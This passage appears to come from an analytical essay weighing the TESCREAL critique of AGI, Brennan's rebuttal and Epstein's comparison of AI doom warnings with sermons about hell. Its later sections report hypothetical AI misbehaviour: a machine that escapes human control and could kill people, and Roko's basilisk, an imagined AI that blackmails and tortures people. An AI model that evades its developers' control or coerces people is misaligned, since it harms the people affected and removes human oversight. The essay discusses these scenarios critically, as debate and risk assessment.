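Gebru and Torres then argue that promises of utopia drive the race to AGI. They quote Kurzweil on the end of illness and Altman's forecast of "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". In a Truthdig article, Torres grants that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but treats the ideologies as no less essential. Tracing investments can't settle how much each motive contributes, because people might fund the same laboratory in the hope of getting rich or of living forever.

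Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on engineering grounds. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches a well-educated person's thinking. Engineers can't tell from either definition what to test. Gebru and Torres's abstract contrasts AGI with systems built for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods. Their example of what goes wrong is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

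This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics. A reasonable reply is that testers can try a general system on thousands of particular tasks and approve it only for those it does safely. That helps a hospital that wants to use a model for one purpose, but it helps much less when a company releases the same model to the public, who will think of uses the testers did not.

Gebru and Torres conclude by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language, for which they can develop safety protocols. They report that Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, even though those companies' models did poorly in those languages.

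### How much of this is about religion

The argument so far doesn't depend on anyone building AGI being religious in any sense. Gebru and Torres don't mention religion in their paper's abstract, and neither does *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. But according to *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026), they argue in the paper itself that the bundle, like Christianity and other religions, relies on a division between utopia and apocalypse. This is a similarity in one respect, and a much smaller claim than Epstein's.

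Torres goes further in interviews, calling the bundle a "secular religion" and matching its beliefs with Christian ones, as Geraci did with Moravec's. The singularity corresponds to the Rapture, and freezing the dead for later revival corresponds to resurrection. In *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, a podcast conversation with Duran, Torres described the extropians as atheists who missed what they had lost with their faith, including the hope of paradise.

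That description also fits Torres, who grew up evangelical, left the church and took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres later left that movement too, partly because of *Race After Technology* by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and now uses the term "ardent apostate". O'Gieblyn took much the same route from evangelical Christianity to Kurzweil's ideas. Two such accounts are stronger evidence than one, but both come from people who had lost a religious faith.

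Religious writers have since made the comparison with religion their main point. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, an article for the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism" with technology as its saviour. Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026) likens the movement's internal quarrels to those between sects. Globaia's guide has a heading on the bundle's "theology" and refers to a "machine-god". Gebru and Torres's main subject was eugenics, but readers who first meet the acronym in these sources could easily think the pair set out to expose a religion.

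### A bundle of people who disagree

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, makes the most thorough criticism in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan points out that the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. Because the term puts them on the same side, it is little help to anyone trying to decide between them.

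Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions outsiders may find strange. Both think human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the creed of everyone taking part, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

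Transhumanists don't agree among themselves either. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as "distinctly schismatic", since Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict core tenets of Max More, who founded extropianism. Sirius interviewed Torres for the magazine *Mindplex* in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, and suspected that even many of the magazine's transhumanist readers would find the wilder projections fantastical. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL history ignores many other strands in the development of AI.

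Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres finds this a bizarre idea of rationality. Brennan replies that moral philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time, and that nobody will face this one. In practice, large funders in effective altruism divide their money between people alive now and people in the future. That is a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, but Brennan's essay doesn't address the evidence about IQ and race.

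Torres answers the charge of lumping people together by saying that "family disputes can be vicious", but relatives share nearly everything else. On this view, accelerationists, who want AI to be developed as fast as possible, disagree with effective altruists about timing, but both groups hope for a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Brennan, who partly agrees, told Religion News Service that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans.

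The answer works for Yudkowsky and the more visionary accelerationists. It works less well for Andreessen if, as Brennan says, he expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. It also risks explaining away every disagreement, unless Torres can say what would put a person outside the family. Wanting posthumans to settle space would be a fair test, and it would exclude an effective altruist who only funds malaria nets. Globaia makes a similar allowance, which leaves a claim that is much easier to defend. It notes that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies and that the paper is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding.

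*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method of tracing ideas to their origins to their own arguments. It argues that nearly everything they say about the bundle echoes theological and political debates of the early and mid-20th century. That may be so, but a claim that echoes old debates can still be true. The same objection applies to rejecting transhumanism because of Huxley.

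### Accepting the end of the human species

In 2025 and 2026 Torres also accused some of these people of being willing to accept a future without human beings. Torres told Duran that the utopia was designed almost entirely by very wealthy white men and would leave out most of humanity. A year later Torres told Religion News Service that humanity would end up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated" even if the race to AGI went as well as it could.

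A few accelerationists have said something close to this. On one of their early websites, they declared "no affinity for biological humans". But Torres also calls transhumanists like Yudkowsky pro-extinction, and Brennan objects that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met.

The dispute depends on what happens to a person who uploads. Brennan thinks an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. If so, biological humanity could end without anyone dying. If an upload is only a copy, everyone who gives up their body to upload dies, however happy the copy is. Kurzweil and Moravec side with Brennan, while O'Gieblyn doubted that an upload would experience anything. Tracing grants and mailing lists can't answer this question. Torres has a stronger point about people who would refuse to upload or couldn't afford to. The pastor Otis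 Moss III, Duran's other guest, expected them to end up in a lower caste.

### Epstein on hierarchy and the digital future

Epstein also writes about caste in the third chapter of *Tech Agnostic*, "Hierarchies and Castes, or, Utopia for White Men", where he describes tech as "a white man's version of Utopia", something he thinks it shares with many American religions. Torres says nearly the same, but on different evidence. Epstein counts who holds the executive jobs and the venture capital, while Gebru and Torres quote leading figures' views on intelligence and race. The two kinds of evidence make a better case together. Epstein's numbers show that tech excludes people, but an industry with no interest in posthumans could have the same numbers, so they don't show that a doctrine is responsible. The quotations show that some people held the doctrine, but not that it affected whom anyone hired.

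Epstein also differs from Gebru and Torres in how he approaches the longtermist future. Crary summarises the hope as vast numbers of digital descendants living for billions of years across the galaxies. Epstein sees this as tech's heaven and worries that such a distant reward makes life now seem meaningless. Gebru and Torres worry about the people harmed in pursuing it. They cite Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. The treatment of a few thousand badly paid workers hardly affects a calculation that includes 10⁵⁸ future people.

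Epstein doesn't name Gebru or Torres in his introduction, but Religion News Service reports that he covers the TESCREAL ideologies in the book. He told the news service that the two camps in the AI debate resemble "sects or denominations", each confident that its view justifies almost anything.

Gebru and Torres accuse specific people of holding specific beliefs, so those people and their friends can respond, as Brennan did for Yudkowsky. Epstein describes a culture that he and his readers belong to, and as Goodwin noted, he writes about his own internet addiction. He also doesn't use "religion" as an insult. Brennan objected to Torres's phrase "secular religion" because atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and added that if this makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion." Epstein, who spent a decade building a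 congregation for atheists, has little reason to disagree. He wants tech's followers to reform it, while Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems they can test.

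## Whether a likeness to religion counts against AI doom

Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI partly because engineers can't test it, while Yudkowsky wants them to stop because he thinks it could kill everyone. Epstein compares warnings like Yudkowsky's with sermons about hell. People who accept that comparison might dismiss a danger that turns out to be real.

### Epstein's comparison with hell

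When Epstein explained his argument to Hendrix in 2024, he began with 80,000 Hours, a website that gives career advice to effective altruists. He said it puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century at 10 percent. He also cited *The Precipice*, by the effective altruist philosopher Toby Ord. Epstein writes "See under: Tech Hell" after the 10 percent figure in the introduction to *Tech Agnostic*.

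He then asked what purpose such a warning serves. He said preaching about hell works because people are afraid to bet that it is false, so they accept teachings they might otherwise question. Anyone who believes they are on a precipice, and that only one guide can lead them to safety, will follow that guide anywhere. If people should doubt tech's claims as they doubt other people's gods, they should be as suspicious of the 10 percent figure as of a threat of hellfire.

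Fear does persuade people, but Epstein's claim about the guide is harder to support. He doesn't quote Ord or 80,000 Hours saying that only they can save anyone. A convert can also escape hell even if others don't, whereas extinction would kill effective altruists along with everyone else, so joining them doesn't make anyone personally safer. The argument better fits a company that warns about AI while building it. Epstein writes in his introduction that tech promises that "it alone can save us because it alone can destroy us."

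The size of the risk matters too. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. A common objection is that the same reasoning would oblige people to obey anyone who made a large enough promise or threat. But a 10 percent risk is large enough to worry about without Pascal's reasoning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Comparing AI doom to hell doesn't show whether the 10 percent estimate is correct.

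### Roko's basilisk

Epstein's example of an "AI hell", Roko's basilisk, does threaten individuals. In the story, a future machine punishes anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. Epstein dates the story to 2011, but the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the original post and dates it to July 2010.

Roko's argument came from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which two agents who understand each other's reasoning well enough can cooperate, even if they live at different times and neither can affect the other. Roko argued that a future machine could blackmail people in the same way. People who could predict that it would punish them for giving too little would feel the pressure before it existed. Other users objected that the machine would have no reason to carry out the threat once it existed, because punishing people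 couldn't change what they had already done. Yudkowsky later added that nobody knew enough about such a machine to make the blackmail work.

Epstein writes that the basilisk shares with hell the need to convert every nonbeliever. But Roko himself thought the threat was a reason never to build that sort of AI, and he was criticising a design that Yudkowsky favoured.

Few of the forum's members seem to have believed the argument. Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong and so not a neutral source, reports that users broadly rejected it. In a 2016 survey of people in and around the LessWrong community, 1,469 answered a question about the argument. Only 5 percent (75 people) thought it was correct, while 23 percent accepted the reasoning but not the conclusion, and 72 percent rejected it. About a fifth said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk at some point, if only for a moment.

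That anxiety partly supports Epstein's argument. The journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* also describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, and interprets the episode as implicit religion in a community that looks down on religion. Yudkowsky's first response, an angry comment, made things worse by telling readers not to think in detail about machines that might blackmail them, in case this gave the machines a motive. He later said that Roko's version had always seemed obviously wrong to him, but that he had worried about possible variants.

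The basilisk is a different claim from AI doom, although it did frighten some members of a forum of atheists with something like hell. Roko imagined a machine built to benefit humanity that tortures people to speed up its own creation. People who warn of extinction mostly fear a machine that nobody can control, and such a machine would not treat people differently for having believed in it. Someone can think the basilisk is absurd and still think extinction is likely, as Yudkowsky does.

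### A motive to exaggerate

On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Barcay made the main objection to Epstein's argument, which is that people who talk about AI in religious terms may still be right. He said a claim isn't distorted just because it is grand. He worried that talk of gods would hide the work of designing the technology properly. Raskin, who thought Epstein underrated what AI can do, expects it to change the world more than social media did.

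Barcay is right about the logic. A company that sells smoke alarms has a motive to frighten people about fire, but houses do burn down. The motive does matter to how much customers should trust the company. If it would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is almost no evidence of danger, and customers should look for evidence from someone with nothing to sell. But ignoring the warning only leaves them with what they knew before, and doesn't make a fire any less likely.

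A sceptic could reply that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it is weaker evidence about whether the world can end, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction. A real danger can also inspire religious awe and terror, as Nye described in the case of the atomic bomb, which could destroy a city.

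Epstein compares tech to religion, but as a tech agnostic he accepts that some of tech's prophecies may come true. On the podcast he said that tech, unlike certain religions, has a "non-zero chance" of causing an apocalypse. Epstein is an atheist, so he presumably wouldn't say the same about hell. His concession leaves open how large the chance is for AI, since "non-zero" could mean one in a billion or one in ten.

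### The apocalypse in Detroit

Epstein would rather people looked at harm that has already happened. He chose to visit Detroit because he admired the privacy researcher Chris Gilliard's posts comparing tech leaders to comic-book supervillains. Gilliard guards his privacy and agreed to the visit only after Epstein arranged for the two of them to interview Jim Starlin, his favourite comics writer and artist.

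Detroit's surveillance cameras belong to a scheme that Epstein calls the Green Light Project. He said they exist to make white suburbanites, who left after the uprisings of the 1960s, feel safe when they come in to shop or watch a game. He added that nobody was trying to make the city better for its residents. Epstein asked whether Detroit was a preview of everyone else's future. Gilliard answered that the tech apocalypse is "already here" and "just unevenly distributed", adapting a remark about the future usually credited to the novelist William Gibson.

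This is a serious complaint about surveillance, but it doesn't count against AI doom. Cameras can harm people in Detroit now, and a future AI could kill people everywhere, including in the suburbs. The two dangers may have a common cause, if companies and governments can install powerful systems without the consent of the people affected. The regulation Epstein wants could then help with both.

Epstein made a stronger point when Barcay asked him whether the grand claims might be right. He answered that people are so fixed on the distant future that they neglect present problems. His example was data centres using perhaps 20 percent of the water in an area near Mexico City, where farmers were running short of water for their crops and animals. He offered no evidence, though, that people who fear extinction do less about water or surveillance than they otherwise would. He also assumed that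 the danger is distant, and teased Kurzweil for always placing the singularity just too far ahead for anyone to check, and "never next month". But some of the people who now warn about extinction are talking about the next few years.

### Extinction in the other three accounts

Geraci's career is the best argument against treating a likeness to religion as a refutation of AI doom. He published his full comparison of AI predictions with biblical apocalypse in 2008 and a book on the risk of human extinction in 2026. He is still undecided about superintelligence but favours regulation, so he evidently doesn't think that finding a religious pattern in the predictions disproves them.

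The predictions he studied also complicate Epstein's division between tech's heaven and its hell, because Moravec welcomed a replacement of biological life that other people would call extinction. Whether that replacement is heaven or hell depends on whether an upload is still the same person.

O'Gieblyn worries more about fatalism. Her Bible school taught that believers could do nothing to prevent the end. Warnings of AI doom usually describe what may happen if companies go on as they are, and someone who accepts them can try to stop those companies. O'Gieblyn's reminder that people choose these technologies is as useful to someone who fears extinction as to someone who doubts it, and is an objection only to those who treat the outcome as certain.

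Gebru and Torres treat fear of extinction as part of the movement that is building AGI, and their history of that movement provides evidence that Epstein lacks about people following those who offer rescue. Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried's companies helped to fund Anthropic. Alarm about AI seems to have helped fund more AI development in these cases, which is a good reason to ask what a warning will lead people to fund, but doesn't show whether the warning is true.

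Torres, the movement's most hostile critic, shares its concern about human extinction and expects the race to AGI to end badly for humanity. Like Yudkowsky, Torres fears that people will lose control of the machines, but also that some of the people in charge want machines to replace human beings.

### Evidence from 2026

Epstein said in November 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence that AI would transform everything. Since then the evidence about what AI can do has become much stronger. Axios reported in September 2026 that over the past year the leading systems had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, cyber capability and their ability to speed up AI research.

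These gains in capability make Raskin's complaint that Epstein was too dismissive look fair. The help with AI research matters most to the argument about doom, because in the worst case that people describe, AI improves AI faster than anyone can understand or contain. But a system can become much more capable and still do what its developers ask.

Whether developers will keep control is a separate question. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He added that most people could then die.

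Christiano's warning is an expert's conditional forecast rather than an observation. An agnostic who wants evidence before believing a threat is real would ask for tests of whether developers can notice and correct a system that stops doing what they want.

Three Anthropic researchers gave starker warnings the same week. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but described ignoring people who see models before the public does as reckless.

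These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but poor evidence that the number is right. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, notes that Hubinger and Marks spoke as individuals, and agrees with another writer that the 10 percent seems to have come from nowhere. Axios explains that inside a lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Other well-known estimates aren't all for the same outcome. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly". These opinions also aren't fully independent, because researchers in the field read and talk to one another so much. Humanity surviving the next ten years wouldn't prove Hubinger wrong, because an estimate a little above 10 percent makes survival the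 more likely outcome.

Epstein's question about motive fits this episode well, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and critics accused it of using fear as marketing. Coxon denied that this was a stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press and admit them in private. If so, the public hears too little alarm. Unlike Epstein's preacher, Hubinger warned of a disaster without promising a rescue. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human aims. That admission also bears on control, because it describes the state of the company's own work.

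Epstein and the people he compares to preachers are closer on policy than the comparison suggests. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he wanted more scepticism about technology and, in most cases, "a willingness to go slower." In his resignation thread, Coxon accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.
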